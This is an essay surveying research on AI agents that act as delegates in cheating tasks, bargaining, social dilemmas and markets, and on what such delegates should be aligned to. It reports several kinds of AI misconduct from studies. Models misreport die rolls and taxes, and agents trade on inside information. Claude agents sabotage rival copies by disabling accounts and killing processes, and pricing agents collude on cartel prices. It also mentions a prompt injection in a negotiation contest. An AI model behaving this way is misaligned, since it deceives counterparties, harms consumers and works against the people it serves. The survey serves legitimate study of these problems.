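Köbis and colleagues used three messages to try to stop the models from cheating. A general one said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a more specific one called inaccurate die-roll reports dishonest, and the strictest prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, where a company sets a model's standing instructions, or at the end of the principal's request.

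All six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually cheated unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the request. A prohibition there also worked best in the tax task, where other messages in the same position were enough to curb cheating by every model except Llama.

A person who wants to cheat won't add a ban on cheating to their own request. A company could append one automatically, as Köbis and colleagues did, but it would have to know the task and which lies to prohibit. Such a ban is easy to write for die rolls but harder for a general-purpose agent, which might file a tax return in the morning and sell a car in the afternoon.

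Changing how people give instructions may be more practical. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. For example, before Hana confirms a dial setting, the interface could show her the false reports that setting would produce. She could still cheat after seeing them.

### From die rolls to bargaining

Falsely reporting a die roll always pays and nobody challenges it, whereas in a negotiation the other side can ask for proof, walk away or refuse to deal with the principal again. Köbis and colleagues point out that their tasks have no social component. Their honesty rates therefore can't predict how often people will have a delegate lie to a supplier.

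The baseline level of honesty is different too. Nearly everyone reported die rolls honestly in person, so honesty had a lot of room to fall when people delegated. Many people think it acceptable to say "I can't go above $19,000" when they could, and if they already bluff in person, delegating may not make them bluff much more. Human agents might also be more willing to bluff about a price than to cheat a charity, which would make them less different from machines.

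The effect of a vague goal seems more likely to carry over to bargaining, because ordinary bargaining instructions are often vague. "Get me the best price you can" is close to turning the dial to profit. If the agent then mentions a rival buyer who doesn't exist, the principal gains from a lie they never asked for and may never hear about, whereas Hana could compare the reported die roll with what she saw.

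Some agents deceive when given only a goal. Wang and colleagues' selfish agent, for instance, usually broke its promises to cooperate. Köbis and colleagues cite work by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which language-model agents seeking profit traded on inside information without being told to. The prompt injection in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition was different because a person had planned the deception and written it into the prompt.

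None of these experiments shows how a principal's wording changes the number of lies a delegate tells in a negotiation. To measure that, researchers could give principals a reason to want a lie, vary whether they have to ask for it explicitly, and check the delegate's claims against the facts. *AI as an Agent* (Hua and Innes, 2026) describes a registered study that would cover part of this. ChatGPT 5 will act for one of two people, under objectives that give different weight to the other person's interests, and the researchers will record its decisions and justifications.

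A rule against lying would also be harder to write for a negotiator than for a die-roll reporter. A seller's agent must be able to keep its principal's minimum price secret, so the rule must allow silence while forbidding false statements. The rule would also have to cover claims that the agent can't check. An agent that tells a buyer the car has never been in an accident may be repeating its principal's lie, and without a record of the instructions, the buyer can't tell whether the agent or the principal made it up.

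## Choosing a delegate as a dilemma of its own

Most of the experiments so far tested delegates in one pairing or one group at a time. But people also choose which delegate to use, and the best choice can depend on what others choose. A seller whose agent refuses to concede may do well against buyers' agents that concede easily, but badly once the buyers switch to tough agents too. Choosing a delegate is then itself a game, and it can be a social dilemma even if every delegate does exactly what its principal wants.

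### Appointing someone tougher than yourself

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that bargainers can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. Suppose Ivan is dividing 10 units with Jana in an ultimatum game. If Jana decides for herself and cares only about her own share, she will accept 1 unit because it is better than nothing, so Ivan offers 1. If she appoints a delegate that rejects anything below 7, Ivan's best offer is 7, since he then keeps 3 instead of getting nothing. The delegate helps Jana because it will turn down offers she would accept, even if it has no skill at bargaining.

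This only works if Ivan can see how the delegate will behave. If he can't, he will offer 1 anyway and the delegate will refuse it, so Jana would have been better off without one. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000) cites Katz's argument that contracts nobody can observe have no value as a commitment, and Bagwell's proof that any noise in the observation removes a first mover's advantage. Jana must also be unable to overrule the delegate quietly. Otherwise Ivan can offer 1, wait for the refusal, and expect her to step in and accept.

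Giving a language model a private prompt usually doesn't create a credible commitment. A seller can claim that its agent has orders not to go below $19,000, but the buyer can't see those orders, and most sellers can rewrite them in a minute. It may be easier to commit through the choice of model. If a company is known to use a model that bargains hard, its suppliers can plan for that without seeing the prompt.

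People also seem to exploit commitment less than they could. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen let responders in an ultimatum game commit in advance to rejecting low offers. When only the responder can commit, they are in the same position as a proposer in the ordinary game, but these responders demanded less than proposers usually do.

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers in an ultimatum game got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to or chose to, even though the delegate was not a commitment device. Responders whose delegation went unobserved got a smaller share, because their delegates seemed more willing to accept tough offers. These delegates were people with a financial incentive to earn more for their principals, but participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study also offered ChatGPT less than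 they offered a person. A responder may therefore get less by appointing a delegate whose toughness the other side can't see.

### When both sides do it

In the 1980s, Fershtman and Judd, Sklivas, and Vickers worked out what happens when two competing firms can both delegate. In the version that Huck and colleagues tested, the firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 60 minus their combined output. Each owner hires a manager, who decides how much to produce. The owner can pay the manager for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which encourages the manager to produce more. Both contracts are public, so a rival manager who sees the bonus should expect higher output and cut their own production to keep the price up. The table shows an owner's profit if the managers respond as the theory predicts.

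| Owner's contract | Rival pays for profit only | Rival adds a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for profit only | 400 | 260 |
| Adds a sales bonus | 450 | 290 |

Each owner earns more by adding the bonus, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both add it than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the owners, but their customers benefit because they pay 12 per unit instead of 20.

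Huck and colleagues had 72 students play the owners and managers over 15 simulated years. Owners chose the sales bonus only 16% to 27% of the time, depending on the version, and they were right to avoid it. In theory, a manager without the bonus would cut output to 16 units when facing one who had it, but these managers produced 21 to 23 on average, which hurt both firms. In the version where the same two firms met throughout, when only one owner chose the bonus, that owner earned about 293 and the rival earned about 272.

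Huck and colleagues think the managers disliked falling behind their rivals and gave up some of their own pay to prevent it. This suggests that the dilemma could return if software replaced the managers. A program that only maximizes its own payoff would back down as the theory predicts, so choosing an aggressive delegate would be profitable again.

### Fair and hard delegates over 10 units

Suppose two principals each choose a delegate to bargain over how to divide 10 units. Two fair delegates agree on 5 each. A hard delegate gets 7 against a fair one, which gets 3. Two hard delegates split the units evenly if they agree, but with probability *p* they fail to agree and both principals get nothing. Each principal then gets 5(1 − *p*) on average.

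| Principal's delegate | Other delegate is fair | Other delegate is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 5 | 3 |
| Hard | 7 | 5(1 − *p*) |

A hard delegate is always the better choice against a fair one, because it gets 7 units instead of 5. It is the better choice against another hard delegate only if 5(1 − *p*) is more than 3, so *p*, the risk of failure, must be below 0.4. Choosing a delegate is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 0 and 0.4. If *p* is 0.2, for instance, everyone picks a hard delegate and can expect 4 units, when they could all have had 5 by picking fair ones.

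When *p* is above 0.4, the choice becomes a snowdrift game, in which each principal does better with the opposite kind of delegate from the other's. In a large population, both kinds can then survive. If a share *h* of principals use hard delegates, a fair delegate earns 5 − 2*h* on average and a hard one earns 7 − 2*h* − 5*ph*. These are equal when *h* is 0.4/*p*. If *p* is 0.5, 80% of principals use hard delegates and everyone averages 3.4 units. If *p* is 0.8, only half of them do, and the average rises to 4. People are better off when hard delegates clash more often, because the clashes discourage others from using them. The worst outcome is when *p* is 0.4, where everyone may end up using a hard delegate and averaging only 3 units.

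*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which 6% of face-to-face negotiations broke down, compared with roughly 15% when one side gave instructions to a human agent beforehand. At 15%, two hard delegates would average 4.25 units each, and choosing a delegate would still clearly be a prisoner's dilemma. The language models in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition failed to agree in 37% of the rental negotiations, which is close to the threshold where the choice stops being a prisoner's dilemma. That figure includes agents of every temperament, though, and pairs of hard agents probably failed more often.

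The example also assumes that a fair delegate always accepts 3 units. If it refuses such a split more than about 29% of the time, a hard delegate earns less than 5 units against it, so nobody facing a fair delegate has a reason to switch to a hard one. At a 15% breakdown rate between hard delegates, the choice is then a stag hunt, in which each kind of delegate is the best choice if nearly everyone else uses it. The managers in Huck and colleagues' study had a similar effect by refusing to give way. Participants in De Melo and colleagues' study programmed agents that rejected most offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20, so people may well choose delegates that reject a hard delegate's demands. An offer of 3 out of 10 is more generous, though, and a language model that tends towards agreement might accept it every time.

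Choosing a more capable delegate raises a similar problem, because the better prices Opus got in Project Deal came at the other side's expense. If everyone upgrades, much of that advantage cancels out, but anyone who was alone in not upgrading would still lose. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* reports that some researchers make the same argument about human agents such as lawyers and estate agents.

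### Delegates that read each other's code

Delegates could also make cooperation easier, because a program, unlike a person, can show the other side exactly how it will decide. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each give a computer a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

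With the payoffs from Dvorak and colleagues, both players then cooperate and get 5 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and can get at most 3. Neither has a reason to change, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though defecting always scores more in the original game. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It works because a player can no longer change their own move without also changing the other player's.

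Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 3 points. The result allows for cooperation but doesn't guarantee cooperation or fairness. For example, two programs could have one player always cooperate while the other defects 40% of the time, for average payoffs of 3.4 and 6.2 points. Both get more than 3, so neither player gains by backing out. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

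The exact-copy rule is fragile, because two people who write the same program with different spacing will defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a sturdier program that cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Without that small chance of cooperating, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead used programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues showed that two such programs do find the proofs and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's, as long as they can search through long enough proofs.

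Language models fit these assumptions poorly. An ordinary program's text determines its move, but a language model's move depends on its prompt, on billions of weights that nobody can read like code, and usually on chance. Companies often keep the weights secret. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note that other agents may only be able to send a deployed model questions, or may know little more than which company made it. Principals also have good reason to hide the prompt if it contains their reservation price, and if they do show a prompt, the other side can't easily check that it is the one in use. Reading an opponent's text also exposes a language model to prompt injection, the tactic that Inject+Voss used.

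One way around this is to have the model write an ordinary program and submit that. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that the best models scored above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about such code. Populations of models with cooperative, deceptive or payoff-maximizing aims settled close to a program equilibrium, which can be mutual defection as well as cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a language model to judge what the other side's code will do, without requiring a formal proof. This is more practical, but the delegate can misjudge its opponent and lose by cooperating.

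Delegates may be able to cooperate without seeing everything about each other. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs that have only a belief about which program they face. If the belief is always correct and certain, the result is Tennenholtz's game, and if it contains no information, the result is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their simulations, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. A trading platform that ran both sides' delegates and certified a few facts about each might therefore get some of the benefit of full transparency without publishing anyone's prompt.

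### Letting the better-paid strategy spread

If delegates can't inspect each other, cooperation depends on which ones people keep using. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked each model to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into code. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got none.

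The researchers then put 12 players into a population. Every player had one of the three attitudes and played everyone else, drawing a new strategy with that attitude for each match. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random, and players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude was left. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude was the one left in 100 runs. In the versions with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

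| Strategies | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Two-thirds aggressive | Two-thirds aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, after self-critique | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after self-critique | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

Aggressive strategies usually did worse than chance, unlike the hard delegates in the 10-unit example, mainly because the matches were long. Most cooperative and neutral strategies began by cooperating and then roughly copied the opponent's last move, so an aggressive player couldn't exploit them for long. With GPT-4o's basic strategies, an aggressive player averaged 2.09 points a round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative players averaged 3.00 each. But against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive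 player did better (1.81) than a cooperative one (1.55). Choosing an attitude was therefore a stag hunt, in which each player did best by matching the other and both did best when both were cooperative.

These payoffs also explain the 66% in the table. In a population with eight aggressive players and four others, aggressive and cooperative players both average about 1.94 points a round, so neither has an advantage and the starting shares determine the odds. With fewer cooperative players, the aggressive ones would have earned more. A market that starts with mostly aggressive delegates could stay that way even though everyone would earn more in a cooperative one.

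Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive strategies by disguising them, because an occasional defection might be an accident. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that luck played a larger part because noise narrowed the differences in payoff between attitudes. Most results moved towards the 33% and 67% that luck alone would produce, and the aggressive strategies still earned less than the others.

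Willis and colleagues also warn that self-critique could be dangerous, because it improved the aggressive strategies without improving the others much. But GPT-4o's aggressive strategies improved by cooperating more. Without noise, when they started as the majority, self-critique reduced how often they took over from 66% to 49%. For Claude, self-critique made an aggressive takeover more likely in every condition.

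### Larger groups and newer models

Retaliation is harder in a large group, where nobody can punish one free-rider without also hurting everyone else. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The model wrote a strategy, which played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Users then compared payoffs with a random peer and sometimes switched to that peer's model and instruction, but they could not see or copy the peer's strategy.

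The games were a public-goods game, a collective-risk game in which half the group had to contribute each round, and a game with a shared resource, such as a forest, that shrinks if too many people take too much. The table shows the results after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible group total to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
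|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups protect cooperation partly because some of them, by chance, include only users who choose the collective attitude. If half of all users choose it, one in 16 groups of four will be made up entirely of such users. These groups earn a lot, and others copy them. Groups of 64 practically never include only collective users, so collective users nearly always share their gains with selfish ones, who earn more.

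In the public-goods game, larger groups also increased the temptation to free-ride. A contributor got back half of each unit contributed in a group of 4 but one thirty-second in a group of 64. This lower return may explain some of the collapse in cooperation, which might be smaller for a public good that becomes more valuable as more people use it.

The most popular delegate in the large public-goods groups was also one of the worst for everyone. GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions ended up with 65% of users, but groups made up only of its selfish strategies had almost the lowest welfare possible. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated enough to do well together, but only 16% of users ended up with them. A delegate that cooperates despite selfish instructions is good for the group, but its user has a reason to switch to one that follows those instructions more closely.

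These shifts occurred even though payoffs only weakly influenced whom users copied. A user who met a peer with the same payoff copied that peer half the time, and the largest possible payoff advantage would have raised this only to 73%. Real users might behave differently, because the simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any concern for other people. But earnings do influence the choice: Terrucha and Köbis's participants were more likely to delegate again if it had paid off. The 2024 model by Terrucha and colleagues had more encouraging results, but its 90% risk of loss made free-riding much less attractive.

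Punishment might help in large groups. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) had language-model agents play a dilemma about sharing a restaurant bill. Some strategies involved punishing defectors and even agents that failed to punish defectors. When agents copied strategies that earned more, higher punishment costs shifted the whole population to cooperation. The agents carried out their assigned strategies without error, so the experiment mostly reproduces an older mathematical model and offers little evidence of whether language models would choose to punish.

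A developer could also supply delegates that always cooperate. Han and colleagues cite models in which a small share of such agents can stabilize cooperation among everyone else. They also cite a model in which people cooperate less once the machines seem cooperative enough to exploit. The machines' behaviour is fixed in advance in these models, but users who can switch might abandon a cooperative delegate as soon as a selfish one earns them more, as most did in the groups of 64.

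## What a delegate should be aligned to

Users in Willis and colleagues' simulations mostly left cooperative delegates for selfish ones, even though everyone then did worse. A developer therefore can't settle how a delegate should behave just by asking what would be best for the group, or just by asking what would sell. It has to decide what the delegate should be aligned to, meaning whose wishes it should serve and which wishes count. There are at least five candidates:

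- **The literal instruction:** the delegate does exactly what the principal told it to do.
- **The principal's payoff:** it gets the principal as much as possible.
- **Reflection:** it does what the principal would want if they knew what it knows and had time to think.
- **Loyalty within limits:** it gets the principal as much as it can without lying or treating anyone unfairly.
- **Joint welfare:** it aims for the largest total gain for everyone in the deal.

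### One van, five offers

Suppose Karim is selling a van that a dealer would buy for $8,500. He tells his delegate to ask for $10,500 and accept nothing less. The only other buyer is Lucy, who runs the bakery next door. The delegate thinks the van is equally likely to be worth $9,000, $10,000 or $11,000 to her. The delegate can make one offer, and Lucy will accept any price up to what she thinks the van is worth. It could also lie that the van has a new gearbox, which would make her think the van was worth $1,000 more.

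| Target | Offer | Chance of a sale | Karim's average gain | Lucy's average gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | $10,500 | 1 in 3 | $667 | $167 | $833 |
| Karim's payoff | $11,000, with the lie | 2 in 3 | $1,667 | −$333 | $1,333 |
| Reflection | $9,500 | 2 in 3 | $667 | $667 | $1,333 |
| Loyalty within limits | $10,000 | 2 in 3 | $1,000 | $333 | $1,333 |
| Joint welfare | $9,000 | Certain | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |

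The $9,500 offer is based on the assumption that Karim sees Lucy every day and would rather share the gain evenly than push her for a little more. Someone else might still prefer $10,000 after thinking it over. The joint-welfare delegate asks for only $9,000 because a higher price might lose the sale. Any price between $8,500 and $9,000 would be equally good for joint welfare, since within this range the price only affects how the gain is split between Karim and Lucy.

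### Orders, and what the principal meant by them

Karim can predict what a literal delegate will do, anyone can check afterwards whether it followed his orders, and nobody can talk it out of them. But Karim probably chose $10,500 without knowing the odds, and he would gain 50% more on average by asking for $10,000.

Most instructions also leave out things that the principal takes for granted. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which doesn't specify the size, the budget or when the shoes are needed. Anthropic also tested agents with conflicting orders by having three copies of a Claude model each rewrite the same program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon treated the others as deliberate obstacles and began to sabotage them, for example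 by disabling their accounts or running scripts that kept killing their processes. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Someone who asks for a program in a particular language presumably doesn't want the agent to use malware against colleagues, even if the request doesn't mention it.

A delegate that aimed at what its principal would want on reflection should avoid this. But it would have to guess what that is, and the agents in Project Swap often misjudged what their principals liked. If Karim's delegate asks for $9,500 because it wrongly guesses that he wants to be kind to a neighbour, it gives away $333 of his money, and he may never find out.

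There may be no right answer for a delegate to guess about what its principal wants. In De Melo and colleagues' study, participants accepted more unfair offers when they decided on the spot than when they programmed an agent beforehand, and it isn't obvious which group knew better what it wanted. Reflection doesn't guarantee decency either, because some people would think carefully about the gearbox lie and still want it told. A delegate can avoid some of the guessing by asking, but a principal who has to answer ten questions may save little effort by delegating.

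### Getting as much as possible

The case for maximizing the principal's payoff is that the other side can look after itself, particularly if it has a delegate too. The principal also never has to wonder whose side the delegate is on. A delegate that held back could hurt people who have no other skilled representative. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition described earlier, told the Financial Times that capable models could give bargaining skills to people who could never afford a representative (reported in Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). She also warned that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

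But compared with an honest offer of $10,000, the lie about the gearbox leaves the joint surplus at $1,333 and just moves $667 from Lucy to Karim. If every seller's delegate told such lies, someone who bought as often as they sold would lose as much as they gained. Buyers would also learn to ignore the claim, and then a seller who really had fitted a new gearbox couldn't charge for it unless the buyer could check. A delegate that cared about Karim's future payoffs might stay honest with a neighbour, but it wouldn't have that reason to be honest with a stranger he would never meet again.

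### Conceding without being asked

The case for a joint-welfare delegate is stronger than it first appears, because Karim will sometimes be the buyer. Suppose everyone sells one van and buys one on these terms, with the seller's delegate always making the offer. The table shows one person's average combined gain from the two deals.

| This person's delegate aims at | Everyone else's aims at joint welfare | Everyone else's aims at loyalty within limits |
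|---|---|---|
| Joint welfare | $1,500 | $833 |
| Loyalty within limits | $2,000 | $1,333 |

Everyone gets $1,500 if all the delegates aim at joint welfare, and $1,333 if they are all merely loyal, because loyal delegates price some buyers out. But each person gains about $500 by switching to a loyal delegate, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and one developer can't solve it alone. *Cooperative Agents*, part of a Cooperative AI Foundation course, treats adoption as part of the design problem, because agents have to cooperate well and people have to be likely to deploy them.

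Another objection, besides losing users, is that Karim asked for help selling his van and the delegate quietly gave up half of what it could honestly have got him. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes something similar in Project Swap, where some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their principals ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Colliander reports that ruthless agents did better there by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the generous agents' principals lost little. They could lose much more in a salary negotiation.

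Some of the Mythos 5 agents in Anthropic's rewriting experiment also gave up their users' goals. They agreed to hold a speed contest between their programming languages, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. This was much better than sabotage, but it meant two of the three users lost out under an agreement they had never seen. The Rust agent had also looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which seems the better response when orders are incompatible.

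Another possibility is to leave each delegate loyal and build fairness into the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among AI agents. If several people wanted the van, an auction would tend to give it to whoever valued it most, without any delegate holding back. If Lucy were the only bidder, an auction wouldn't help much, because Karim's delegate could set a reserve price of $10,000 and the original problem would return.

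### Loyalty within limits

Loyalty within limits is roughly what people already expect from a lawyer or an estate agent. Karim gets the most he can honestly get, and Lucy can believe what the delegate tells her. I don't think any of the other targets is a better default, but this one depends on someone setting the limits.

Honesty is the easier limit to specify. The delegate may keep quiet about the dealer's $8,500, but it may not lie about the gearbox. Fairness is harder to specify because people disagree about what counts as unfair. If the van is worth exactly $10,000 to Lucy, she gains nothing by paying that much, but some people would call that just a good sale. A narrower rule would stop a delegate from exploiting an obvious mistake, such as when the GPT-5.1 buyer accepted a price that would have lost it money.

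Honesty also costs Karim $667 on average in this example, so he has a reason to look for a delegate without such limits, as many of Köbis and colleagues' participants did. Limits will probably last only if a law or a trading platform imposes them on every delegate.

### Aligned delegates that do badly together

Even a delegate that serves its principal perfectly can be part of a bad outcome. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control, which is whether each delegate acts as its principal wants, from cooperation, which is whether the delegates work well together. Either can fail because the parties want different things (a problem of alignment) or because the delegates aren't good enough at getting what they want (a problem of capability).

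Their example has two self-driving cars choosing between the Autobahn, worth 6 points, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, each loses points to congestion: 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose each car pursues exactly what its passenger wants. The Autobahn is then the better choice for each car whatever the other does, since it yields 3 points instead of 2 if the other car is there and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both cars therefore take it and get 3 points each. If they split up, they would average 4 points, and on a daily trip each passenger could get that average by taking turns on the Autobahn.

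Sourbut and colleagues define a measure for each of the four possible failures. The last column applies their formulas to the two cars.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Rescale the principal's and the delegate's payoffs to the same size, and subtract half the distance between them from 1 | 1 |
| Individual capability | Take the range of payoffs the delegate could get, given what the others do, and find how far up that range it gets | 1 |
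| Collective alignment | Subtract from 1 the average distance between each delegate's payoffs and the group's, after rescaling | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | Find how far the delegates get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible average | 0 |

Individual alignment is 1 if the principal and the delegate have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. Collective alignment is 1 if all the delegates have the same preferences. The cars score 0 for collective capability because they do no better than the equilibrium of 3 points. If they took turns and averaged 4 points, they would score 1.

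The loss can be far larger than this. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable delegates can lose almost everything there is to gain, even in a game with two players and two moves. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 100 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 101 and the other gets 0. Two delegates that each do the best they can for their principals will both defect and get 1 point each.

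Giving delegates similar goals doesn't solve the problem either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number in points, and whoever named it also takes 2 points from the other. Their interests are almost the same because both want the lower number to be high. But each gains by going just below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are games in which collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1 and the delegates still lose nearly everything.

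Their main theorem puts a ceiling on how far the principals' average payoff can fall short of the best possible one:

loss ≤ misalignment + *r* × [individual mistakes + (1 − collective capability) × (best average − worst equilibrium average)] + remainder

Here *r* converts the delegates' units into the principals'. For the two cars, *r* is 1, and misalignment, mistakes and the remainder are zero. The ceiling is therefore (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1 point, which is what the passengers lose.

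Delegates can each be perfectly aligned with their own principal and still measure gains on different scales. For example, one might count its principal's gains in cents and another in dollars. If they cooperate by maximizing the sum of these counts, they will give the first principal's gains a hundred times the weight of the second's. Even perfect scores for control and cooperation therefore guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

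Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one measure at a time, keeping the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability. They could estimate alignment from fairly limited data. Estimating capability was much harder because it requires knowing what the delegates could have achieved and seeing them act both separately and together.

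### Cooperation at other people's expense

The framework counts only the principals' welfare, so a successful price cartel would get a perfect score for collective capability. Anthropic tested for cartels with a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy the cheapest. Competition should push the price down towards cost, because each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others. Three to eight agents took part, all with the same wholesale price and instructions to maximize their own profit.

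When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

Suppose the product costs the sellers $10 and 100 customers buy it at $14 instead of close to $10. The sellers gain about $400, and the customers lose the same amount. If another 20 people would have bought it at $10 but not at $14, the gains from those sales are lost, so the total surplus for everyone falls even though the principals' joint surplus rises.

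Other experiments suggest that this isn't unique to Claude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly to avoid price wars. Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt substantially changed how high prices went. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, in which every model tested used a chat channel to agree on price floors.

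Most of the five targets do little to prevent collusion. A payoff-maximizing delegate will collude whenever that raises its payoff. A shop owner might approve of collusion on reflection, at least if there were no risk of a fine. Honesty doesn't help, since cartel members can be honest with one another. Even joint welfare fails if it covers only the parties to the agreement. The limits on a loyal delegate therefore have to protect outsiders too. A ban on discussing prices wouldn't be enough, because the agents didn't need to discuss them to collude.

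Agents that collude in one game won't necessarily cooperate in another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes such failures partly to copies of a model acting alike and expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more. Greater intelligence may not make agents more cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites work by Li and Shirado in which models optimized for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas.

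### How models judge other people's cooperation

A delegate with a duty to be fair needs some standard of fairness, including how to treat someone who has behaved badly before. Language models don't share one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a person who either helped or refused to help someone with a good or bad reputation. The models rated the person who had helped or refused.

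All the models except Llama 2 7B agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. They disagreed about how to judge someone who helps, or refuses to help, a person with a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues compared the models' answers with four norms from the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others. For each norm, they then used a mathematical model to calculate how often people would help if everyone judged by that norm and agreed on everyone's reputation. The calculation assumed that the benefit to the person helped was five times what the helper gave up.

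| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | How often people help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad | about 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | about 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | about 24% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | about 96% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. GPT-4o was close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help someone good, and these small lapses were enough to keep cooperation low.

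The best norm also depends on whether people share their opinions. Suppose Mia refuses to help Noah because she thinks he is bad. Under stern judging, observers who also think he is bad will approve of her, while those who think well of him will condemn her, so disagreement about Noah spreads to Mia. When everyone kept their own record of reputations, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. Image score did only moderately well but held up better, because observers only needed to know whether someone had helped. A norm that works for delegates on one platform with public ratings could therefore fail among delegates from different companies that each keep private records.

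These results show what could follow from the models' judgments, not what has happened. Pires and colleagues assumed that everyone consults the same model and always accepts its judgment. The models are also old, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2.

### "What if everybody did that?"

Psychologist Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, want to base the standard for delegates on human moral reasoning. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) describes their plan to measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements, and to test which human mechanisms, such as norms and reputation, help groups of agents cooperate. One starting point is the question "What if everybody did that?", which fits the moral judgments of even young children.

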